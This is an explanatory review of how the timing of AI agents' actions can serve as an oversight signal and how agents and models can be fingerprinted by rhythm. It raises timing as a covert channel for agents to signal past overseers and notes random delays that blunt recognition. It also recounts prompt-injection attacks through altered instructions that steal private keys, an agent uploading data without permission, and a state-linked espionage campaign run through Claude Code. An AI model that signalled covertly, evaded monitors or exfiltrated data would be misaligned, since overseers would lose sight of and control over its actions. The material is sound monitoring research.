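# The Timing of AI Agents' Actions as an Oversight Signal and a Covert Channel

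## Tool calls, timestamps and the measures of rhythm

An AI agent is a language model that software called a harness runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a description of the situation. The model replies with an action, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. Each request to an outside function is a tool call. Computers timestamp most events, so an agent leaves a record of when it acted as well as what it did.

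The rhythm of an agent's actions might reveal that an outsider has hijacked it, usually by planting instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection), or that the agent is sending data out of a system without permission (exfiltration). Agents might also use the rhythm to pass signals that an overseer does not notice. Timing would then be a covert channel, which is something not meant to carry messages that is deliberately used to communicate. Both possibilities depend on how much of the timing comes from the model and how much from the machinery around it, because random delay from the machinery can hide both warning signs and messages.

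Exfiltration can happen without an attacker. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public paste site solely to get a link that its browser tool could cite.

### One step of an agent, and where the time goes

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex repeat a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed timings of this cycle. For example, after an agent runs a set of software tests, the harness adds the test output to the session history and sends the whole history to a server that runs the model.

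A request may have to queue at the model server. Servers handle many users at once and generate text for a batch of requests together, so one very long prompt slows down the other requests. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a short request took 8.0 milliseconds per token (a word or a piece of one) when it ran alone on the server, and 14.4 when two long requests were in the same batch. *JS²* (2026) found that, as more requests run at once, queueing overtakes text generation as the main delay inside the server.

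Next the server reads the prompt. Most of an agent's prompt is old, since every step repeats the history so far, so the server keeps its intermediate results in a prompt cache and processes only the new part. In the runs of Yuan and colleagues, the cache supplied between 84.6 and 99.5 percent of the input. But cached material takes up expensive memory, and the production system that Chang and colleagues studied deleted it after five minutes. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about 4,300 real sessions of Claude Code and Codex, cache misses began to appear once a session had paused for more than five minutes, and nearly every step missed after an hour's pause. A long pause therefore tends to slow the next step.

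Then the model writes its reply, one token at a time. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models the time this takes as

T = (time to first token) + (number of tokens) / (tokens per second).

For Codex, Zhu and colleagues report medians of 3.1 seconds to the first token, 184 tokens of output and 61.3 tokens per second. Adding the wait for the first token to the time needed to generate the output gives about 6.1 seconds. Medians of separate quantities need not add up like this, but the result is close to the 5.7-second median they observed for both agents together.

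A good part of that output is hidden reasoning, the intermediate text that many models produce before they act. Claude Code and Codex store it only in encrypted form. Codex reports its length, which came to 36.8 million of the 90.1 million output tokens in the same traces, or about 41 percent. Yuan and colleagues ran two open models with reasoning switched on and found shares from 29 to 68 percent. An observer cannot read this text but can see the delay it causes, which grows with its length.

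The reply names a tool, and the harness may ask a person for approval before the tool runs. Most calls are quick, but a few are extremely slow. In the traces of Zhu and colleagues, calls of more than a minute made up 4 percent of calls and 85 percent of tool time. *SPORK* (2026) reports a median of 1.19 seconds for tool calls in a web-browsing test, while one call in twenty took 70 seconds or longer. Call times also vary widely within a single job. In one coding run that Chang and colleagues followed, the slowest command, a software package installation, took 171 times as long as the fastest, a small text operation.

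When a tool fails, the agent usually tries again, and it can retry excessively. Yuan and colleagues found that the open model Gemma, with reasoning switched off, tried to edit files 2,757 times in a set of data-analysis tasks and failed 95.4 percent of the time. It averaged 108.8 turns per task, compared with 18.0 with reasoning switched on.

An agent can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent. The parent then makes one very long tool call, during which the sub-agent makes calls of its own. If several sub-agents run in parallel, their actions interleave, and an observer who pools them measures a combined rhythm rather than that of any single agent.

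Agents spend the remaining time waiting. A session may sit idle until the user types something or a timer fires, as with the heartbeat scheduler that wakes agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The harness also stops now and then for compaction, in which the model summarises a history that has grown too long. In the production traces of Chang and colleagues, the median coding-agent session was working for only 20 percent of its lifetime.

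| Source of delay | Measured length | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | 5.6 ms on an idle service, 200 ms on a busy one, for a small text-search request (Chang and colleagues) | Infrastructure |
| Reading the prompt | 0.5 s with a working cache, 2.2 to 3.5 s when the cache overflows (Yuan and colleagues) | Infrastructure, and the length of the history |
| Generating text, hidden reasoning included | Median 5.7 s; one in ten above 22.2 s (Zhu and colleagues) | Mostly the model, through the length of its output |
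| Running a tool | Median 0.3 s; one in ten above 13.6 s (Zhu and colleagues) | The model's choice of command, and the machine |
| Running a sub-agent | Means from 56 s to 916 s, depending on model and task (Yuan and colleagues) | The model's choice to delegate, and the machine |
| Overhead around a tool call, approval included | Median 0.13 s; one in a hundred above 10 s (Zhu and colleagues) | Infrastructure and people |
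| Compaction | Mean 156 s (Chang and colleagues) | The harness |
| Waiting for the user | Median 1.4 min; one in ten above 20.6 min (Zhu and colleagues) | People |

These figures range from a few milliseconds to more than 15 minutes, or about five orders of magnitude. Half of them come from traces that 43 developers recorded of their own daily work, so other workplaces may well differ.

The model influences how much it writes, how long it reasons, which tool it calls, and whether it retries or delegates, but it does not control the queue, the other requests in the batch, the lifetime of the cache, the network or the person at the keyboard. Measurements of the share of time each side takes up disagree, so they do not settle which side matters more. Yuan and colleagues attribute 71 to 98 percent of run time to the model. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026)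 attributes 13 to 48 percent to tools and up to another 9 percent to the harness. Results for agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard are close to opposite. Model calls for planning and reflection took 76 to 96 percent of the time in *OSWorld-Human* (2025), while the desktop environment alone took more than 70 percent in tests by Chang and colleagues.

When Chang and colleagues raised the number of requests that the server processed together from one to four, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds, and the bottleneck of their desktop agent moved from the tools to the model, although the agent and its tasks had not changed. A rhythm measured on one deployment therefore describes only that agent on that deployment, and a baseline may no longer hold after a change of settings on somebody else's server. Running times can also vary widely when the settings are fixed.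 Bühler and colleagues ran each task ten times under the same conditions, and the standard deviation of the running time ranged from 7 to 85 percent of the median.

### Who can record the times

The harness is the closest place to the agent where its actions can be timed. By default, Claude Code and Codex log every session with a timestamp on each message, tool call and result. Zhu and colleagues built their dataset from such logs.

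A tool gateway is one step further out, between the harness and the tools. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the harness reaches a tool through a client and a server under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. Whoever operates that server can time the requests that pass through it but learns nothing about calls that go elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues instead put a gateway between the harness and the model server, and gave each agent its own key to tell which agent sent each request.

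The operating system can log every program that starts, every file that a program opens and every outgoing connection. An observer on the network sees the times and sizes of packets, even where encryption hides their contents. The operator of a website that the agent visits has the least information, because the operator sees only the requests that reach that site, and network delays affect their timing. If the agent works on local files for twenty minutes, the operator sees no activity.

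The measured duration of a tool call depends on where it is timed. Codex reports how long each tool ran, and its log also shows how long the agent waited for the result. Over some 253,000 calls, Zhu and colleagues counted 341.5 hours of running time and 418.1 hours of waiting. They suspect that approvals explain the longest differences. Failing to time some tools can be more misleading. *DynAMO* (2026), which describes a system that coordinates several agents in industrial maintenance, at first measured the share of time spent in tools as zero because the external tools were not timed. After this was fixed, the share was about 9 percent.

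An agent's log of its own work records nothing smaller than a single action, a gap that Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy to fill. When the agent runs a script, the log holds the command and its result, but not the files that the script read, the programs it started or the computers it contacted. In their example, an attacker has altered a set of instructions for checking citations so that the agent runs a helper script first. The agent's log shows a single command that finished successfully, but the operating system's record shows that the script opened the user's private keys and then connected to an outside server. In the harmless version of the task, a few lines of code that looked up seven titles in a bibliographic database made 35 separate connections, which the agent's log recorded as one action.

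AgentSpy runs the agent inside an isolated virtual machine and records network traffic and system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It covers every process the agent starts and does not rely on the agent's own account of what it did. But it leaves out very frequent calls, such as repeated reads from an open file, and cannot show what the model was reasoning about.

Those 35 connections matter more to the study of rhythm than the stolen keys do. The agent's log contains one event where the network has 35, so the same stretch of work can look like a pause in the log and a burst on the network. Any figure for an agent's rhythm therefore needs to state where the timing was measured. AgentSpy uses its timestamps for little more than putting the calls in order, and its analyses then work from what the agent touched and how often.

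### Gaps, variation and burstiness

Latency is the delay between a request and its response. A gap is the time between two consecutive actions, and it may include several latencies and some idle time. Researchers who study event sequences call this gap the inter-event time or inter-arrival time.

An agent might send off four file reads in one reply, spend twelve seconds generating the next reply, send off four more and then pause again before its ninth action. The eight gaps between its actions might be 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 12, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 14.5 seconds. They add up to 28 seconds, so their mean is 3.5. Their squared distances from the mean average 32.08, and the square root of that, the standard deviation (SD), is 5.66. A second agent that acts exactly every 3.5 seconds also performs nine actions in 28 seconds, so it has the same rate but a different rhythm.

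The coefficient of variation, or CV, captures the difference as the SD divided by the mean. It is 1.62 for the uneven agent and 0 for the even one. The physicists Kwang-Il Goh and Albert-László Barabási proposed a measure of burstiness, the degree to which events cluster in time with long pauses between the clusters. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, write it as

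B = (SD − mean) / (SD + mean) = (CV − 1) / (CV + 1).

This maps the CV onto a scale from −1 to 1. The even agent scores −1, and the uneven one scores (5.66 − 3.5) / (5.66 + 3.5), or 0.24. In a Poisson process, events arrive at random at a constant average rate, so the time since the last event doesn't help predict when the next will come. The gaps between these events have an SD equal to their mean, which gives a CV of 1 and a B of 0.

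Neither the CV nor B depends on the unit of time, so doubling every gap leaves both unchanged, but adding a fixed delay to every gap does change them. If a busy gateway adds one second to each of the uneven agent's gaps, the mean rises to 4.5, the SD stays the same, and B falls from 0.24 to 0.11. A single long wait has a much bigger effect. If the perfectly even agent has one extra gap of 84 seconds, the 1.4 minutes that Zhu and colleagues found to be the median wait for a user, its B rises from −1 to 0.34, which is higher than that of the agent that actually works in bursts. Unless an analyst first excludes the pauses that people cause, both measures will mostly reflect the timing of people rather than of the agent.

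The number of events also limits how high B can go. Kim and Jo show that n gaps cannot have a CV above the square root of n − 1, so the highest possible B with eight gaps is 0.45. The median session in the traces of Zhu and colleagues has 25 tool calls, and therefore at most 24 gaps, so its B cannot exceed about 0.65. A long session can therefore score higher than a short one just because it is long. Kim and Jo offer a corrected measure that can reach 1 at any length, and on that scale the uneven agent scores 0.52.

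Neither the CV nor B depends on the order of the gaps. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, treat order as a separate cause of bursts. They call it memory and measure it by the correlation between each gap and the next. In the uneven series, a long gap never follows another long one, and the correlation is −0.25. Moving the two long gaps to the end, side by side, raises it to 0.73. Goh and Barabási found that the burstiness of earthquakes comes from both causes, while that of human activities such as e-mail and telephone calls comes almost entirely from the spread of the gaps. For agents, the order may well matter, because a lapsed cache lengthens the step after a pause.

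The word "burstiness" has another meaning in discussions of AI, unrelated to timing. GPTZero's help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* defines it as how much perplexity varies over a document, where perplexity measures how hard the wording is for a language model to predict. GPTZero dropped burstiness from its detector of AI-written text in autumn 2023.

### Scoring a detector

A few standard figures describe how well a detector turns measurements into alarms. The security test of AgentSpy illustrates them, although AgentSpy's alarms come from fixed rules about system calls (for example, that an agent must not open a private key) and not from rhythm. Bühler and colleagues tested five kinds of attack that arrive through altered instructions. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in all. The agent carried out the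 attack in 18 runs. AgentSpy raised an alarm in 14 of those and in none of the other 32. The four attacks it missed were all of one kind, a change to a setting inside the agent's own workspace that would do harm only later.

Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 14 of 18, or 0.78. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 14 of 14, or 1.00. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.88. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 0 of 32. For detectors that give each case a score, AUROC is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

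No false alarms in 32 runs is a good result, but the test was small. A detector with a true false positive rate of 9 percent would also raise no false alarms in about one such test in twenty. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose one session in a thousand is bad, and a detector has a recall of 0.78 and a false positive rate of 1 percent. In a thousand sessions, it will probably catch the bad one and flag about ten harmless ones, for a precision of around 7 percent. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 percent of the time, which is why Google's introductory machine learning course advises against judging by accuracy when one kind of case is much rarer than the other.

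## Recognising a typist or a model by its timing

Keystroke dynamics is the study of whether people can be told apart by their typing rhythm. A login page could check the rhythm of a password as well as its characters, and a monitoring program could keep checking that the same person is still at the keyboard. Researchers have measured how well this works and how quickly it stops working. Their results are a useful precedent for recognising an AI agent from the gaps between its actions.

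### How a computer recognises a typist

A keyboard reports two events for every key, the press and the release. Dwell time, or hold time, runs from the press of a key to its release. Flight time runs from the release of one key to the press of the next. In an example from the data in Killourhy and Maxion's *Keystroke Dynamics*, a typist held the full stop for 149.1 milliseconds and pressed the letter t 248.8 milliseconds after releasing it, so the two presses were 397.9 milliseconds apart. Flight time can be negative, because people often press the next key before releasing the last one.

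During enrolment, the system collects several samples of a person's typing and builds a template from them, such as the average of each dwell and flight time and how much it usually varies. During matching, it scores how much a new sample differs from the template and rejects the sample if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects the real user more often. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostor samples accepted equals the share of genuine samples rejected, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

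In 2009 Killourhy and Maxion compared 14 detectors on the same data. They asked 51 people to type one ten-character password 400 times each, in eight sessions at least a day apart. Each detector learned a user's rhythm from that user's first 200 repetitions. It then scored the user's last 200 repetitions, along with five attempts by each of the other 50 people. They repeated this with each participant as the genuine user.

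The best detector had an average equal error rate of 9.62 percent. At that rate it would reject about 19 of the 200 genuine attempts and accept about 24 of the 250 false ones. It measures how far each timing is from the user's average, divides that by how much the user normally varies on that timing, and adds up the results. For example, a user might hold one key for 100 milliseconds, give or take 10, and pause for 250 milliseconds, give or take 50, before pressing another. In an attempt with timings of 130 and 280, both are off by 30 milliseconds, but the hold adds 3 to the total and the pause adds only 0.6. Without this scaling, the same detector had an error rate of 15.29 percent. More elaborate methods did not necessarily do better, and one neural network had an error rate of 82.83 percent, far worse than guessing.

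Some typists were much easier to recognise than others, with a standard deviation of 6.94 percentage points between users. The design may also have made the task a little easier than it would be in real use. The impostors' attempts were the first five times they had typed the password, while the genuine user had already typed it 200 times, so some of the difference in their timing could come from practice.

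Passwords are a convenient case because every sample contains the same keys. *TypeNet* (2020) deals with free text, where people type whatever they like. It is a neural network trained on 55 million keystrokes from 68,000 people. *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (2023) describes it as a Siamese network, meaning the same network processes two typing samples and learns to give similar outputs when one person produced both. It can therefore compare samples from new people without retraining. The evaluation increased the number of test users from 100 to 100,000, none of whom were in the training data, and *TypeNet* reports the first evidence of competitive performance on free text at that scale.

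### Why a typist's rhythm drifts

A typing rhythm that identifies someone today may not identify them next month. *A Survey of Biometric keystroke Dynamics* (2009) points out that tired or sweaty hands can change a person's pattern considerably within a day. Keyboard type, key layout and posture also affect it. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026), which covers eight weeks of typing, reports drift that began in the first weeks and kept growing. Its explanations include practice, natural variation in movement and hardware changes. By contrast, the same paper cites a study of more than 15,000 people in which fingerprint match scores hardly deteriorated over periods of up to twelve years.

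One remedy is to keep updating the template while the person uses the system. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012), in *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update*, found that different ways of evaluating such updates can lead to contradictory conclusions from the same kind of data. Updating is also risky because a system that wrongly accepts an impostor will start to learn the impostor's rhythm.

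### From typists to agents

Recognising either a typist or an agent by timing relies on a stable source producing a stable distribution of gaps between actions. The gaps must also differ more between sources than within one. People meet both conditions reasonably well over short periods, because the same hands and habits produce every keystroke. An agent is less obviously a single source, since the model, the harness and the server each contribute to a gap.

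In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded the keystrokes of seven web-browsing agents on a test website. The open-source agent Skyvern left 9.52 milliseconds between keys on average, close to the 10-millisecond delay set in its source code. Browser Use, also open-source, is coded to wait 18 milliseconds between keys and hold each one for 1 millisecond. The website measured a gap of 5.31 milliseconds and a hold of 10.19 milliseconds, probably because the browser held back some of the events and then processed them in bursts. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet pasted their text. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields directly, but when instructed to type, it left less than a millisecond between keys.

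These typing rhythms can identify an agent, but they reveal little about the model because they are mostly constants that a programmer chose and the browser altered. If a model has characteristic timing, it should appear in the longer gaps, while the model processes a page and generates its next action.

### Fourteen models in one harness

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, looked for such a rhythm. They ran 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots of a web page and turns its replies into clicks, scrolls and key presses. Nine had downloadable weights, and the researchers ran these on their own server. They reached the other five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, through outside services. Two of the four sets of tasks involved answering questions with Wikipedia, and the other two involved shopping on Amazon. Each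 model attempted each of the 1,050 tasks once, for a total of nearly 15,000 sessions.

A script inside the web pages recorded the time of every click, scroll, key press and page change to the millisecond. The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, 15 of which concern timing. These include the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between actions, the delay before the first action, and separate averages for clicks, key presses and page changes. Another compares the gaps in the second half of a session with those in the first, to detect agents that slow down as their history grows. The remaining numbers describe what the agent did, such as how far it scrolled and how widely its clicks were spread over the screen.

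They then trained several classifiers to identify the model behind a session. The best was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. They trained it on half of the tasks and tested it on a separate quarter.

The paper's headline F1 of up to 96 percent is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the Wikipedia sets. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all 14 models, was between 0.73 and 0.79 depending on the task set, well above the score of about 0.07 expected from guessing. Scores for individual models varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.66 and 0.75, and the lowest score was 0.45, for the small model GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets.

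These scores are not directly comparable with the equal error rates for typists, because a password system checks one claim about who is typing, whereas this classifier has to pick one model from a list of candidates. The task gets harder as the list grows. On one of the Wikipedia sets, macro-F1 fell from about 0.97 with two candidate models to 0.78 with 14.

On one of the Wikipedia sets, Lugoloobi and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many questions a model got right and how easy it was to recognise (r = 0.14), so the classifier does not seem to be simply sorting good agents from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model, with 88 percent of its answers correct, and the classifier recognised it with an F1 of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model specialised in operating screens, got only 3 percent right, but the classifier recognised it with an F1 of 0.90.

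The researchers used SHAP values to estimate how much each input contributed to the classifier's answers, and timing accounted for most of the contribution. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the most influential inputs included the standard deviation of the gaps, the mean time between clicks and the time to the first action. The models differed in how long they paused and in how much those pauses varied, and a CV or a burstiness score combines these two quantities.

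Enrolment is fairly cheap. Fewer than a third of the training sessions, or roughly 50 per model on the larger task sets, were enough to come close to the full score. Recognition takes longer:

| Events seen in the session | Macro-F1, average over the four task sets |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| All | 0.75 |

Every recorded key press counts as an event, so ten events could be little more than one typed search query. Some of the early weakness may also come from the test's design, because the classifier was trained on complete sessions, and a feature such as total duration means something different when a session has just begun. A classifier built for short sessions might do better, but it would still have only a few gaps between events to work with, and these give a poor estimate of the mean gap and an even poorer one of the standard deviation.

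### Changing the task, the harness or the server

The scores above come from sessions that differed from the training data only in the question or product. Lugoloobi and colleagues also changed one condition at a time between training and testing. The last column gives the scores after they trained the classifier on a mixture of both conditions.

| What changed | Models | Guessing | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 after mixed training |
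|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 0.07 | 0.73 to 0.79 | |
| Task set, same website | 14 | 0.07 | 0.41 to 0.56 | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| Website | 14 | 0.07 | 0.26 to 0.30 | Not reported |
| Harness | 6 | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Inference engine | 3 | 0.33 | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.94 to 0.97 |

The harness result is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model has its own characteristic timing. The researchers also ran six of the models in Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot. When a classifier was trained and tested within the same harness, macro-F1 was around 0.8 for either harness. A classifier trained in one harness and tested in the other did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse.

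Mixed training fixed this, probably because the classifier learned what each model looks like in each of the two harnesses, not because it found a pattern that holds across harnesses. It would presumably fail again on a third harness until somebody collected labelled sessions there too. The same is probably true of tasks. Training on both Wikipedia sets gave good results on both, while a classifier trained on Wikipedia scored only 0.30 on Amazon.

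The inference engine, the software that runs the model on a server, made much less difference. Lugoloobi and colleagues served three models with two common engines, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on one engine scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other. Timing features alone scored 0.80 to 0.85, and features of the actions alone about 0.70 to 0.73. So the rhythm did not come only from one engine. The engine probably does have some effect, since training on both raised the score to 0.94 or more.

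The test covered only three models and two engines, and the researchers did not vary the graphics processors or the location of the servers. In the main experiment, each model ran in only one place, so part of what distinguishes GPT-5.4 from a Gemma model in these data could be the difference between OpenAI's servers and a university machine with two graphics processors. Server load could have a similar effect, since a busier server generates text more slowly.

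The researchers also did not follow agents over time, as the eight-week study did with typists. They collected all the sessions in about three days and did not repeat the collection. A provider can update a model, move it to other hardware or become busier in much less than eight weeks. We therefore don't know how long an agent's template stays valid, though I expect this to depend more on the provider than on the agent.

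### Random delays and unfamiliar models

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether random delays between actions would hide a model's identity. A classifier trained on undelayed sessions performed much worse as the delays grew. After retraining on delayed sessions, it largely recovered on all four task sets, mainly by relying more on the agent's actions, such as where it clicked, and less on their timing. In a smaller test with four models, asking the agents to follow a standard browsing procedure also lowered macro-F1, from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96.

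Neither measure gives lasting protection against a website that can collect new sessions and retrain. The researchers present this as a risk to users, because a site that knows which model is visiting could choose an attack known to work on that model. The recovery depended on seeing the actions, so an overseer who has only timestamps cannot count on it.

The classifier also did poorly with models it had not been trained on. The researchers left out one model at a time, trained on the other 13, and measured how well the classifier could tell the missing model's sessions from those of the familiar models. Most AUROCs were above 0.60, but many only slightly. The best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one of the Wikipedia sets. Seed-2.0-Lite, which had the best scores when it was included in training, got 0.47, 0.46 and 0.38 on three of the four sets. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the classifier tended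 to rate the unknown model's sessions as more familiar than those of the models it had learned.

This is a serious limitation for oversight. Naming one of 14 known models helps a website identify its visitors, but someone watching an agent for signs of trouble usually needs to notice behaviour that no earlier session contains. On this evidence, a high score for recognising known models is a poor guide to how well a method will notice a new one.

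### Recognising agent products

Two other studies from 2026 aimed to recognise whole agent products, each with its own harness. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents: the open-source systems AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and the computer-use agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent visited the same seven pages of a test website 30 times. The researchers added 30 human visitors and three conventional web crawlers for comparison.

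Their classifier identified the visitor correctly 85.7 percent of the time using only nine features of request timing. This figure would be lower for agents alone, because the crawlers were almost perfectly recognisable. The F1 scores of the six agents ranged from 0.72 for AutoGen to 0.95 for ChatGPT, with a mean of 0.84.

AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern could be told apart fairly well by their timing, with F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.79. All three ran on GPT-5.4-mini, so the choice of model cannot explain the differences. AutoGen had the longest gaps between events on a page, which Kang and colleagues attribute to it calling the model for every action. They conclude that request timing depends more on the agent system's design than on the type of agent, and that it may shift with the task or the website. These three agents also had the lowest scores of the six. Sharing a model may have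 made their timing more alike, but it is hard to be sure with one model and three harnesses.

Classification by timing again required a long record. Macro-F1 from timing alone stayed around 0.30 through the first 30 requests of a visit, far below the same features' score on complete visits.

Both product studies report nearly perfect scores when the classifier also uses clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movements. Kang and colleagues reached 100 percent accuracy, and the FP-Agent classifier reached an F1 of 0.999, with human visitors as one of the categories. Those scores are for agents repeating tasks that were in the classifier's training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on two of their three tasks and tested on the third, F1 fell to 0.80 for a discussion forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for booking a flight. Many of the behaviours that identified the agents also had little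 to do with timing, such as pasting text instead of typing it or jumping straight to a button without moving the mouse.

Neither study established how well a fingerprint survives an update. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents, and they expect its performance to decline as agents change. Wang and colleagues saw little change in most of the commercial agents during data collection, but the browser details that ChatGPT Agent reported changed, probably because OpenAI had altered the system behind it.

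### What the rhythm identifies

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that models differ in their timing even when the harness is fixed. Kang and colleagues, three of whose agents used the same model, found that timing also varies with the harness. A classifier trained to tell six models apart lost that ability when the harness changed, so these classifiers recognise a particular combination of model and harness, on a familiar kind of task. They probably also depend on the infrastructure. Server load and caching clearly affect timing, but none of these studies moved a model to different hardware or a different location to test whether the classifier would still recognise it.

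The premise therefore holds for agents only in the narrow sense that a stable combination leaves a reasonably stable distribution of gaps, at least over a few days. A company that runs one agent in its own harness is in the best position to use this, because it can collect plenty of labelled sessions and knows when it has changed something. Even there, a long session that fits the template is only moderate evidence that the usual combination produced it. A mismatch is less informative, because it could be caused by a different model or just as well by an update to the harness, an unfamiliar task or heavy load at the provider.

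## Telling a person from a program by timing

Someone who sees only when an account acts might suspect that a program runs it if it acts faster or more regularly than a person would. Speed is much stronger evidence than regularity, because people need a minimum amount of time to read and type. People can keep regular hours, and programs can act in irregular bursts.

### Too fast for a person

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it links to the Chinese state and calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as scanning networks and testing stolen passwords. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to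 find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the work was automated, based on the operation's tempo, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. Activity peaked at thousands of requests, with a sustained rate of several operations per second. Nobody can read a result, choose the next step and type it that quickly, so the tempo is good evidence of automation. It is weaker evidence for the exact share of the work, and Anthropic does not show how it arrived at its estimate.

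A single agent would have struggled to keep up that rate too. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex typically took 5.7 seconds to generate one reply. Several operations per second probably came from many agents working at once, or from tools that made many requests on an agent's behalf. GTG-1002 ran groups of Claude instances and gave them ordinary network scanners and password crackers, which were faster than people long before language models existed. Anthropic knew that Claude was involved because it could see the requests to its own model. A victim who saw only the fast traffic could have inferred that a program was behind it, but not that the program was an AI agent.

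The tempo also could not show whether the activity was malicious. The operators split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and they told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. A genuine test with the same software would have run at much the same pace. Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually led to the attack's detection, but the campaign was already under way by then.

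An earlier project used response times to look for AI agents among ordinary attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a honeypot that the research organisation Palisade Research put online. A honeypot is a server deliberately left vulnerable to study whoever breaks in. Text on this one contained hidden instructions that took some understanding to follow, such as a command that required the name of the first US president. Simple attack scripts ignore such text, but a person could follow it, so the researchers also measured how long each attacker took to respond. In their own trials, agents running on GPT-4o usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

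In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and only eight attackers followed the hidden instructions. One of them passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this one was probably a person who had chosen to follow the instructions, but they could not exclude a slow agent. Most of the scripted bots responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed helped identify AI agents only after the hidden instructions had ruled out the scripts.

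The response-time test has found little since. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million interactions. Fourteen had passed the hidden-instruction test, and three of those had also passed the response-time test. Ten of the 14 came from three internet addresses, and all ten responded too slowly to pass the response-time test.

The small number of fast responders may be due more to the threshold than to the attackers. Reworr's post *Hunting for AI Hackers* sets the limit at about 1.5 seconds, but a model that reasons before it acts can easily take longer. The typical step of Claude Code or Codex takes 5.7 seconds, so it would look human on this test. Newer models are also better at refusing hidden instructions, so the first test probably misses more agents than it used to. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026)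 describes a way to identify an attacker's model and harness without needing the agent to obey a hidden instruction.

Speed has also been used as evidence on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where people could secretly post through an agent's account. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) examined an account called Dominus that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, which would require typing about 1,400 characters per second. Lewis concludes that such timing rules out human puppeteering. It rules out a person typing live, but a person could still have written the comments in advance or told the agent what to write.

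Four other Moltbook accounts together posted 131,399 comments, about 32 percent of all those collected up to early February 2026. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, concludes that one person ran all four with a script. Li's text analysis complicates this conclusion because it found the comments more varied than those of ordinary accounts. If Li is right, the comments were plainly automated but under a person's control, so their speed shows how they were posted but not who decided what they would say.

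### People act in bursts

The argument from regularity rests on research into how people space their actions. Simple models used to treat people's actions as a Poisson process, in which events come at random. In *The Origin of Bursts and Heavy Tails in Human Dynamics* (2005), Albert-László Barabási showed that people instead sent several e-mails in quick succession and then none for a long time. Very long gaps were far more common than a Poisson process allows.

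Barabási attributed this pattern to people doing their most important task first. An important task gets done almost at once, but a less important one can wait a very long time as more important tasks keep arriving. In a simulation of this rule, most tasks waited briefly and a few waited extremely long, much as in the e-mail data.

Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues gave a rival explanation in *A Poissonian Explanation for Heavy Tails in E-mail Communication* (2008). People sleep at night, work during the day and take weekends off, and they tend to send several e-mails in one session. In this model, the chance of starting a session changes with the hour and the day of the week, and within a session people send e-mails at random times but at a steady average rate. The model produces bursts and very long gaps without assuming that people rank their tasks.

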